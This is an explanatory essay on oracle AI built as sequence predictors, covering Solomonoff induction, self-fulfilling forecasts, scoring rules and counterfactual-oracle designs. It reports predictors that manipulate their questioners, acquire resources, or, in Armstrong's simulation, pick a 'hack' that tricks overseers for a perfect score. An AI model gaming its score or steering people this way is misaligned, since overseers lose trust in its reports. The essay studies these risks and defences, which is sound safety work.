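# Oracles Built as Pure Sequence Predictors

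## The proposal: an oracle that only predicts the next observation

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only outputs information, such as answers or forecasts, and leaves people to decide what to do with it. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that people regularly propose oracles as a route to safe superintelligence. Oracles are appealing because a machine that acts on people's behalf has to share their values in some detail, while one that only answers questions might not need to share any of them.

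Whether it can depends a lot on how it chooses its answers. Suppose the designers give it the goal of answering as many questions correctly as possible, and it chooses each answer to increase that total. Then it is an agent like any other, except that it can act only through its answers. Easier questions, extra hardware, or a questioner who is easy to satisfy would all raise the total, so the machine has a reason to word its answers in ways that bring these about.

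A pure sequence predictor takes past observations and outputs probabilities for the next one, and does nothing else. Its specification includes nothing about questions or about answering them well.

Luke Muehlhauser made this distinction in a taxonomy posted to LessWrong in March 2012, working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey. According to *Oracle AI*, he separated True Oracle AIs, which are goal-seeking machines with goals about answering, from "Oracular non-AIs", which are closer to very large calculators. True Oracle AIs would be safe only if their goals fully matched human values, and anyone who could write such goals down could skip the oracle and build a well-meaning agent directly. Among the non-AIs, an Advisor computes what people ought to do, a Question-Answerer computes the answer to a question, and a Predictor turns a body of data into a probability distribution over future data.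 Muehlhauser warned that a powerful Predictor might still behave as if it sought goals, because its forecasts can influence the events they are about.

### Solomonoff induction

A Predictor is modelled on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin made rigorous a few years later. Sterkenburg (2026) sets out the mathematics in *Solomonoff Induction* and is fairly sceptical about what the method achieves.

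We write everything observed so far as a string of zeros and ones, and consider every program that could have printed it. Before looking at the data, we give each program the weight 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A ten-bit program gets 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior. A program's weight is the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

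The predictor then discards every program whose output disagrees with the recorded data. It keeps hypotheses that involve chance, but multiplies each one's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data. The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is the remaining weight assigned to that outcome, divided by the total remaining weight.

A toy version with three hypotheses shows the arithmetic. The record is 010101.

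| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight after 010101 | Chance it gives to 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Alternate six times, then ones | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 × 1/64 = 1/256 | 1/2 |

The coin started with twice the weight of "alternate", but after six observations it has only 1/32 as much. In units of 1/256, the remaining weight is 32 for "alternate", 1 for the odd-looking second hypothesis and 1 for the coin, or 34 in total. The weight behind 0 is 32 + 0 + 0.5 = 32.5, so the chance that the next bit is 0 is 32.5/34, or about 0.956. If the next bit is 1 instead, "alternate" is ruled out, the second hypothesis has the most weight, and the chance of another 1 after that is 5/6.

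The full method has a remarkable limit on its total error. A forecaster's loss on each bit is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that then came. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the right bit, and one bit if its forecast was fifty-fifty. The source that produced the data has some starting weight w. The probability that the whole mixture gives to the record is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and the true source's term is w times the probability that source gave to the record. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most −log₂ w. For a weight of 2^(−length), this is the length of the source's program in bits.

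For "alternate", the total loss over an endless sequence is at most three bits. The toy predictor does better because it considers few rivals. With the three weights scaled up to sum to one, its total loss is about 1.5 bits over the first six observations, and it would lose less than 0.1 bits more if the alternation went on forever.

Sterkenburg shows that the same limit holds against any computable predictor on any sequence, even if that predictor isn't the true source. So the mixture does well wherever some computable method does well. But the limit applies only to the total excess loss. If the true source takes a million bits to write down, the limit allows up to a million bits of excess loss and doesn't restrict when the bad forecasts come. Sterkenburg argues that the method is reliable because it gives every computable source some positive weight, not because it prefers short programs.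 And since a program's length depends on the language it's written in, two people who choose different languages can start from very different weights.

A larger problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every pattern a computer can produce. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and writing down whichever bit it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable. A computer can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right probabilities, but each one isn't guaranteed to be closer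 than the one before. Using them requires deciding when to stop, and if a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

So any machine built on this model differs from the ideal, and what is true of the ideal needs a separate argument before it applies to the machine. Much of the disagreement about these oracles comes from this difference.

### Karl's bootstrap

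In April 2011 a LessWrong user called Karl proposed building such a machine anyway. *Oracle AI* lists the post with one point and 25 comments, so it didn't attract much attention, but the proposal is unusually concrete.

Karl wanted a good approximation to Solomonoff induction that runs in reasonable time. The ideal method has to run every program, including those that take longer than the age of the universe. He proposed using a "program predictor" instead, a function that takes a program and quickly returns a good guess at its output. An accurate predictor would remove the need to run the slow programs.

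That moves the difficulty to getting an accurate program predictor, which Karl proposed to bootstrap. The process starts with a predictor that is mediocre but good enough to improve on, and a score for how accurately a candidate program predicts other programs within a fixed number of steps. The mediocre predictor estimates which program below a certain length would score highest. That program is then run and checked for accuracy, and the process repeats if it falls short. For the initial predictor, Karl looked to research on logical uncertainty, which studies how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to work out.

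Another user asked how anyone could measure a candidate's accuracy without already having a good program predictor. Karl answered that the score has a definite meaning, since it is what you would get by running all the short programs for an enormous number of steps and comparing the results with the candidate's guesses. Nobody can carry out that calculation, so the existing predictor has to predict its result. The user replied that the old predictor is then used to judge the new one, and nothing pushes the new one to correct the old one's faults. Karl responded that a decent predictor need not treat its own predictions as perfect, and that it should predict that it will get some short programs wrong.

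This does not really answer the objection. A forecaster can correctly estimate that it is right seven times out of ten without identifying which three predictions are wrong, and a candidate that makes the same errors will look good precisely where both fail. Another comment came closer to a fix. Good prediction is equivalent to good data compression, so one can test a predictor by how far it compresses the output of randomly configured simple machines, without relying on another predictor's forecasts. But this works only for programs fast enough to run, and the slow ones are the reason for wanting a program predictor.

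### Asking by conditioning

Karl planned to read the finished machine's predictions rather than ask it questions. His example was to feed it the past publications of the Singularity Institute, a research group working on the safety of advanced AI, and have it predict the future ones. With luck, those would include a complete theory of how to make AI safe.

The general technique is to condition the predictor on an opening and see what it predicts next. As in the toy case, the probability of a continuation is the weight behind the opening followed by that continuation, divided by the weight behind the opening alone. The opening can be real, such as a collection of past papers, or invented. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* suggests giving GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the start of a sentence announcing that scientists found a cure for cancer in 2030, and letting it fill in what the cure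 was.

The oracle forecasts what people would write, which is only sometimes true. If the institute's researchers were going to publish a mistaken theory, a perfect predictor would output that theory. People announce cancer cures in novels and advertisements for quack medicine as well as in newspapers, so the continuation has to cover all of those. A more accurate predictor does not help here, because the oracle was built to predict what people would write and is already doing that.

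To close the gap, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on statements that distinguish "someone claimed x" from x itself. Most ordinary text would be recorded as a claim made by a certain author on a certain date. The plain form, x, would be reserved for direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate. A user could then ask for the probability that a hypothesis is true instead of the probability that somebody asserts it. The paper specifies what this sorting must achieve but not an algorithm for doing it.

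Human ability also limits what predicted papers can contain. Training a system to imitate the people in its data does not push it to surpass them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a predictor can go further, because an opening may imply that more capable people will exist, and the predictor then forecasts their work. It still cannot go beyond what some conceivable human could write, though that may be enough for a cure for cancer.

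### Does choosing beliefs require a goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had criticized the whole family of proposals in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), three years before Karl's post. He disputed the claim that an oracle needs no goals because it just answers questions. He argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn, distil its data, choose an answer and improve its own code. Almost no arrangement of a computer's memory does any of this, so a machine that gets superhuman answers has hit a very small target, which is what optimization means. Yudkowsky thought people miss this because answering a question feels effortless, as when someone glances at a watch and says "7:30" without noticing that they wanted anything.

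*Oracle AI* restates the argument in terms of beliefs. Many beliefs are possible and few are correct, so any process that ends up with the correct ones must have selected them and has the goal of selecting correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal. At the extreme, the oracle might convert all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky's post does not argue that the oracle would seize resources, but a commenter called Vladimir did, writing that accurate beliefs are a goal like any other and bring the usual subgoal of acquiring resources.

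Vladimir was answering another commenter, Shane, who had described a system very close to a pure sequence predictor. It combines its data into one huge probability distribution, and people use it by looking up the chance of one event given another. Shane said that you put the data in, the algorithm updates the distribution, and then it halts. He compared it to GZIP, the file-compression program, on an absurdly large computer. Vladimir admitted that he could not fully explain why some complicated programs are as harmless as a rock while others would reach outside the box. He guessed that a system becomes dangerous when its model of the world treats its own hardware and its surroundings as parts of one computation. Shane found that plausible, and worrying, because the line between the two kinds of system might be thin.

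A commenter on Karl's post made a blunter version of Shane's reply. A black box that prints the correct Solomonoff probabilities for the next bit would have no reason to manipulate its operator, the commenter wrote, because it only reports the value of a formula. The commenter contrasted it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward. AIXI would manipulate people into rewarding it, but without the rule for choosing actions, nothing would be left to do the manipulating.

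This reply seems right for the ideal predictor. Solomonoff induction does select severely among hypotheses, but it weights each program only by its length and its fit to past data. It never compares possible futures and prefers the one where its forecasts come out better. Yudkowsky's argument conflates being the result of selection with selecting outcomes.

The reply is much weaker for any machine one could build, because its time is limited and something has to decide which programs are worth running and which data matter. This is the "deciding how to think" that Yudkowsky had in mind. He argued that a predictor powerful enough to be interesting would have to find and run arbitrary programs that describe its surroundings, and that one of those programs might itself contain an unfriendly AI. Later writers developed a related worry into the malign prior argument, which holds that simple programs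 containing agents could gain weight in the universal prior and bias its predictions. In response to Yudkowsky, Shane fell back on a fixed, more limited method of compression. When Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, Shane guessed that it could not, though a somewhat richer method might approximate their effect. The limited method was clearly passive, but it might be too weak to be useful.

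The commenter with the black box also backed down a little after another user pointed out that a forecast can come true because people have heard it.

Current chat models begin their training as predictors, like Karl's machine. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, which supplies the independent measure of accuracy that his bootstrap lacked. They then train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them. The resulting model no longer outputs its best forecast of what text comes next. Its training has favoured whatever its evaluators liked, so it is closer to the oracle that picks its answers to score well.

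## How a forecast changes what it forecasts

In the thread under Karl's *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* (2011), the user roystgnr eventually got the black-box commenter to back down, but roystgnr's first argument failed. It was that a machine with limited computing power can approximate a steady world more accurately than a variable one, so asking it for accuracy gives it a reason to make the world steadier, and the world would be much steadier without people. The commenter replied that the box isn't trying to reduce variance.

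Roystgnr's next argument didn't depend on the oracle's goal. Suppose a predictor has learned a rule that predicts the next observation from earlier ones, and the rule has worked well so far. Then people start acting on its forecasts. The next observation now depends on the forecast as well as on the past, so the old rule starts to fail, and an accurate rule has to include its own output among its inputs.

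The question becomes what will happen once people read the forecast, and their reactions can make the outcome worse. Roystgnr thought that a list of people likely to kill someone tomorrow would get much longer if the police were going to read it and send armed teams to break down doors. The chance of a world war within ten years might rise if governments responded to a high forecast by arming or striking first.

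### Reaction functions and fixed points

The reaction function maps an announced forecast to what then happens, or to the event's resulting probability. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct once people have heard it.

Social scientists argued about whether such forecasts exist long before anyone proposed oracles. As Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, used a theorem of Brouwer's in 1954 to show that at least one fixed point exists if the reaction function is continuous. For a single probability, a plot of the resulting chance against the announced one shows why. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal.

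A reaction function that jumps may have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In the example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Infections always surge without distancing and never surge with it. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, because any forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many.

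There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Each would be correct if the newspaper printed it, and the bank's finances are the same in all three cases.

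### Does exact Solomonoff induction escape?

The black-box commenter had at first thought that Solomonoff induction was immune. It considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact model of it. But a machine that approximates Solomonoff induction is computable, so one of its hypotheses could describe the machine, its readers and what they do with its forecasts. The commenter conceded that such a machine might produce self-fulfilling forecasts. Another user agreed that Solomonoff induction itself was safe, but on the grounds that it does not optimize for low error.

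These are good reasons to think that the ideal predictor never picks a forecast because of the effects it would have. But it still updates on whatever happens next, including events that its own forecasts caused.

Vanessa Kosoy described a small model of this in a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). In each round either A or B happens. The predictor is Bayesian, like Solomonoff induction, but each of its hypotheses assigns A the same probability in every round, so none allows for the effect of the forecast. The predictor picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and announces an outcome sampled from it. B always happens if the predictor announces B, and A happens 99% of the time if it announces A.

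If the predictor announces B in half of the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them. The record then contains slightly more B than the forecasts did, so the predictor shifts a little towards B. The same thing happens at every other frequency, until the predictor announces B practically every time. A lean of one percent is enough to ensure that A almost never happens, even though people would have followed a forecast of A almost as faithfully as a forecast of B.

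### Drift and search

Kosoy's predictor drifted to a self-fulfilling forecast by ignoring its own influence while learning from results it had influenced. A system can also find such a forecast by search, comparing candidate forecasts by how accurate each would be if announced. The two processes can produce very different forecasts from the same starting point.

Forecasts can drift in the bank example if the newspaper's AI observes how often runs occur after each forecast and announces that frequency next time. If it first announces 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%. Announcing 47.6% then lowers the chance to 44.6%, and the forecasts keep falling to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecasts rise to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because the reaction function has a slope greater than one there, so any small error grows.

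Treutlein and Hudson prove more general results of this kind in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If a system adjusts its forecast to match the outcomes while treating them as given, it can settle only at a fixed point. Which one it reaches depends on its starting forecast and on details of the training. They consider this safer than search because nothing steers towards a particular fixed point, but a bank could still fail because the first forecast happened to be 70%.

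Now suppose the AI searches instead, and the newspaper grades it by quadratic loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run and 0 for no run). Forecasting that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss. Once readers have seen that forecast, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected loss is 0.054. The best forecast at the low end, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078. So the search selects a forecast that makes a bank run very likely, though it lowers the expected loss by only 0.024 and still overstates the chance of a run.

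### Which route would a real predictor take?

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this in 2012, under an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticizing the Singularity Institute. One commenter thought the real danger of oracles was search, because an oracle by definition selects the forecast most likely to be correct, and a powerful one can model what each forecast would cause.

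Another commenter was sceptical, replying that someone would have to build this in deliberately. A searching system has to contain a powerful predictor, so an engineer who had built that predictor could simply use it on its own. The reply was that a predictor's behaviour is an ordinary fact about the world, and the predictor has a lot of data on it. A general-purpose predictor might therefore take its own forecasts into account without anyone asking it to. The sceptic partly conceded the point, saying that if a predictor learned that its forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, it would probably keep making such forecasts. They agreed that they would have to look at specific algorithms to say much more.

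In 2019 John_Maxwell defended a version of the sceptic's view, arguing that a learning algorithm gets no special information about itself. If its world model includes the predictor at all, the predictor is represented like any other machine whose outputs appear in its data. The algorithm also can't use its answer as evidence before computing it. Finding a forecast that stays accurate after it is announced takes an extra step, like that of a famous stock analyst who checks whether a column would move the share price and rewrites it until it would still be true once published.

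Lukas Finnveden objected that this depends on how developers train the system. If they train it on a fixed set of past data, its forecasts can't change the answers they are graded against, so training doesn't favour taking their influence into account. If developers instead have it forecast future events and adjust it according to what happens, versions that find fixed points will do better, so training will favour them.

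Live data alone doesn't produce search. Treutlein and Hudson show that ordinary gradient training leads to drift, because it adjusts the forecast against the outcome that occurred and treats that outcome as given. Search returns if developers try many learning algorithms and keep the ones with the lowest accumulated loss, because algorithms that make the world easier to predict accumulate less loss. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies economic competition between predictors as another such pressure.

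The routes can also overlap. Abram Demski, whose short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic had prompted John_Maxwell's post, described a person who tends to do whatever the machine forecasts, provided they can see how. The forecasts make this person's behaviour more regular, and the machine learns which patterns work best as suggestions. Together they reach a fixed point, though neither is searching for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it will predict the result directly, and some of the search will then happen inside its computation.

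Denying the predictor any model of itself may not prevent this, as John_Maxwell's follow-up explained. Suppose two identical predictors, A and B, each have full information about the other and none about themselves. Someone asks A about an event that depends on what B is about to tell an important official. B is nearly always right in A's data, so A rejects as implausible any future in which B's forecast fails. In the remaining futures, B makes a forecast and the official's response makes it true. A needs no concept of itself to find this fixed point, only the belief that reliable predictors exist.

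### Armstrong's simulation

In June 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong simulated predictors of both kinds. At each step the predictor outputs a number x between −5 and 5, the outcome is a number y, and the loss is (x − y)². The average value of y depends on x and equals x at two fixed points, −2 and 4. The standard deviation of y also depends on x. It is 0 when x is below −2.5, 1 when x is between −2.5 and 1, and equal to x when x is above 1. A forecast of 4 is therefore right on average but has an expected loss of 16, while a forecast of −2 has an expected loss of 1. Armstrong also placed a "hack" in a tiny region around 2.5, where a forecast gets a perfect score by tampering with the set-up or tricking the people in charge.

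The predictor that ignores its influence started at a random number and from then on announced the average of all the y values it had seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. The searching predictors spent their first 1,000 steps trying a fixed list of forecasts, then kept using the one with the lowest average loss.

| Predictor | Final forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs | 16 |
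| | −5 in 30.7% of runs | 9 |
| Searches 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| Searches 101 values, in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the hack | 0 |

The drifting predictor did badly by its own measure, with a lower loss in the early steps than after it had settled. It could not settle at the fixed point at −2, because the reaction function has a slope of 2 there. A forecast slightly below −2 produces an outcome about twice as far below it, which lowers the average. Three tenths of the starting range lies below −2, close to the share of runs that sank. Those runs stopped at −5, where the average outcome is −8, only because Armstrong didn't allow lower forecasts.

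The searchers had much lower loss, but the one with more options used the hack. The shorter list prevented this only because it contained just whole numbers and the hack lay between two of them. Armstrong drew the curve by hand to produce these behaviours, so the percentages don't show how often real systems would go wrong. It is still worrying that the predictor with the best score is one that nobody should use.

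The 11-option searcher's choice of −3 is odd in a less obvious way. Whenever it announced −3, the outcome was −4, so it was wrong by exactly one every time. This scored no worse than announcing −2, which was right on average but with some noise.

### The best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. It is proper if no report scores better than an honest one when forecasts don't affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The quadratic rule is strictly proper, but honest reports are no longer guaranteed to score best once forecasts affect the outcome.

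Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event's chance 0.2 + 0.2p. There is one fixed point, 0.25. Write q for the chance after the announcement. The expected quadratic loss is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The right-hand term is the loss that even a perfectly accurate forecaster would incur because the event is uncertain. Normally the forecaster can't affect q, so its best choice is p = q. Here a lower p also lowers q, which makes the event less uncertain.

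At the fixed point, the loss is 0 + 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 0.167 instead, the chance becomes 0.233 and the loss falls to 0.0044 + 0.1789, or about 0.1833, which is the lowest possible. The best-scoring report therefore understates the chance by almost seven percentage points, even though the forecast has little influence and only one report is correct.

Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive by comparing a scoring rule to a betting market. A trader who already holds many bets on an election candidate may gain by buying one more at too high a price. If the purchase makes the candidate more likely to win, the trader's other bets rise in value, which can make up for overpaying.

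A better scoring rule can only partly fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions whose only fixed point scores worse than some other report. Such functions are not rare. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

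They also limit the size of the error. For the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the error is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function times the report's distance from one half. In the example, this limit is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067, which equals the error we found.

With two outcomes, designers who know a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the rule must penalise the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A model trained on such a rule might forecast accurately near two thirds and much less accurately near one half. The model would also still favour one fixed point over the others, always either the highest or the lowest.

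With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain level for every reaction function with a given limit on its slope. When forecasts have slight influence, that level rises roughly in proportion to the influence. This matters because most forecasts people would want, such as tomorrow's share price or the text of a future paper, have far more than two outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly chosen reaction functions, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring report under the quadratic rule and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

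All of these theorems are about a forecaster that accounts for its influence on the outcome when it maximizes its score. A predictor that drifts toward a forecast, without searching for the one that scores highest, can end up at an accurate forecast in cases where a score-maximizing forecaster would not.

### Accurate and harmful

Accuracy is not enough either, as an example of Armstrong's shows. A rich donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, then tears up the cheque and writes one for a pound less than your prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves your charity with nothing.

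If the donor adds a pound instead, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Neither the original cheque nor the size of the adjustment matters in either case, so a penny would have the same effect as £100. A predictor that announced whatever the last donor gave would reach the same result, but slowly. With donors who subtract a pound, its predictions would start at £1,000,000 and fall by a pound each time until the charity received nothing.

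Armstrong admits that the donor is far-fetched. Real donations depend on many people and on settled purposes, and where forecasts do sway events, as in politics, the outcome was often close anyway. The danger is greater when a forecast changes what people try to do. Armstrong imagines that the owner of a company making $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes that disaster is coming and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is $10 million, the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much, cancels everything else to pay for it, and perhaps succeeds.

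*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more ordinary version in medicine. Suppose a model gives a patient a poor chance of survival, so the doctors decide against a demanding treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast will look correct in the hospital's records, even if the treatment would have worked.

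Armstrong's extreme example is a forecast of a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell SUPERINT when each number is replaced by the letter at that position in the alphabet. An owner who took this as a hint to build a superintelligence might then earn exactly that amount. A predictor that has only moved among ordinary forecasts is very unlikely to reach such a number, and Armstrong says the same of simple sequence predictors. He worries more about a system that gradually gets better at steering people, starting by learning which everyday forecasts they tend to fulfil, such as a forecast of zero profit that leads shareholders to close the company.

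## Designs that remove the influence or the choice

A forecast that nobody reads can't change anything, but it is also useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed grading the oracle only on answers that nobody reads and letting people read the rest.

One design uses a reward-maximizing oracle. In most rounds, the oracle answers, gets zero reward and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer is erased before anyone sees it, and an automatic grader waits for the event and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased, so its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads it. What happens in that case doesn't depend on the answer, so the scoring rule again rewards honesty.

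A test of this design used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero in the rounds where nobody saw the forecast, but stayed well above zero in the public rounds, where the profit was always 30% higher than it had forecast.

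### Armstrong's counterfactual predictor

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the reward was needed or whether a plain sequence predictor would be enough. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that the predictor is enough.

The predictor has a history h of past observations and forecasts. In some rounds, chosen at random, the set-up deletes the forecast before anyone reads it and adds a marker, e, to the history. The predictor learns from these rounds what tends to follow e. It then always forecasts the next observation given h followed by e, even in rounds where the forecast is not deleted and people will read it. This is the same conditioning Karl wanted to use to get future papers out of his machine, with e as the last item of the opening.

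The design needs one condition. For any observation o and any two forecasts p and p′,

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

The condition is that the content of a forecast has no effect once the forecast has been erased. It fails if a technician reads the deleted file and trades on it.

In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% on days when the newspaper prints no forecast. The counterfactual predictor announces 30%, readers react, and the chance becomes 24.6%. The predictor learns only from days without a forecast, so it announces 30% again, whereas one that learned from this result would start moving towards 10%. The reaction function's three fixed points therefore don't affect the counterfactual predictor's forecast. Armstrong's donor, who gives a pound less than predicted, also becomes harmless. Without a prediction, the donor gives the original £1,000,000, so the predictor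 forecasts that amount and the charity gets £999,999 instead of nothing.

Armstrong also suggests running the predictor with and without e to see how much its forecast could change events. With e, it gives a 30% chance of a run. Without e, it should give 24.6% if it has enough data from days when readers saw such forecasts, so printing the forecast lowers the chance by 5.4 percentage points. The second number has to stay private, because if the newspaper meant to print it, readers would react to that number instead and the predictor would again have to find a fixed point. The comparison also covers only the quantity being forecast, so it might miss the effect of a profit forecast that gives the owner a dangerous idea but leaves the profit unchanged.

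Armstrong's June 2019 simulation included a predictor of this kind. Each round had a 1-in-10 chance of erasure, which replaced the announced number with 0. The predictor announced the average of the outcomes it had seen in erased rounds. Outcomes average 1 when the announcement is 0, so the predictor's announcements converged to 1. The hack at 2.5 could not make its forecasts more accurate in erased rounds, because the people the hack would trick never saw those forecasts.

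Armstrong reports that the loss went to 0, but that figure leaves out the noise. The outcome under erasure has a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 1. In the public rounds, announcing 1 leads to outcomes that average 2, so the expected squared error is 2. This is higher than the 11-option searcher's error but far lower than the 16 or 9 of the predictor that learned from every round.

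### Training on the unread rounds

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the design in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure just makes the current round a training example. The system stores its forecast in a protected place, the actual outcome occurs without any influence from the forecast, and a simple distance measure compares the two. People read the forecasts from the other rounds, and the system learns nothing from those rounds.

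This answers a difficulty from the argument over John_Maxwell's post. Training on past data gives a system no reason to seek fixed points, but the data go out of date. Training on live data can reward forecasts that make themselves true. This design uses live data and hides the forecasts. Because the draw comes after the system has made its forecast, the system can't treat training rounds differently. In a passage Dai quotes, Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if the learner can't predict the draw, there can't be any noticeable difference between the data it trains on and the data it meets in use.

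*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same alternation for a system that does seek reward. The system is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by using the answer to influence the world. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where they don't.

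This design makes the system learn slowly. If each answer has a 1-in-10 chance of being erased, the system learns from only a tenth of its rounds, and users get no answer in those rounds. Someone also has to find out what happened in each erased round. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. For Karl's question about future research papers, a single training example could take years.

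*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids real erasures. Its oracle plans inside a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, while real users see every answer. The real record therefore has no blank screens to learn from. The paper suggests using past occasions when the answer people saw was to a different question and told them nothing about the current one. Users lose no answers this way, but someone has to judge which answers were uninformative, and there are no erased rounds to check that judgement against.

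### The wrong world?

Heitzig objects to counterfactual answers in general, because anyone who reads one knows that its premise, "assuming nobody reads this", is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the forecast for. In the Covid-19 example, suppose policymakers would do nothing without a forecast. A counterfactual predictor then forecasts a surge, the policymakers impose distancing, and the surge never comes. The forecast didn't match what happened, but it was a very good warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that when we ask about risks, we want self-defeating forecasts.

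But someone affected by the reaction, such as an investor deciding whether to leave money in the bank, wants to know the chance of a run after everyone has read the newspaper. The counterfactual predictor's 30% is not an estimate of that chance, and can be very far from it when readers react strongly.

### Several predictors at once

When an erasure hides one forecast, people may still see others. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then be forecasting a world where people had read the second one's answer.

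People may do this unintentionally. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators who badly want an answer to ask again in different words. The answers to related questions would then contain much of the information the erasure was supposed to hide.

A commenter on Dai's post raised the case of several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market. When one group's output is erased, traders still see the other groups' outputs, so the oracles learn from one another's influence. Dai "vaguely" agreed and asked for a specific example.

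The bank provides an example. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual predictor, and readers who find no forecast in one paper turn to the other. If the first paper prints 50%, readers see that forecast on days when the second paper's is erased, and the chance of a run on those days is 47.6%. The second predictor learns from those days, so it prints 47.6%. Readers then see 47.6% on the first paper's erased days, when the chance of a run is 44.6%. The forecasts slide to 10% through the same numbers as they would for a single newspaper that learned from its own printed forecasts, so erasure achieves nothing even though each predictor follows Armstrong's rule.

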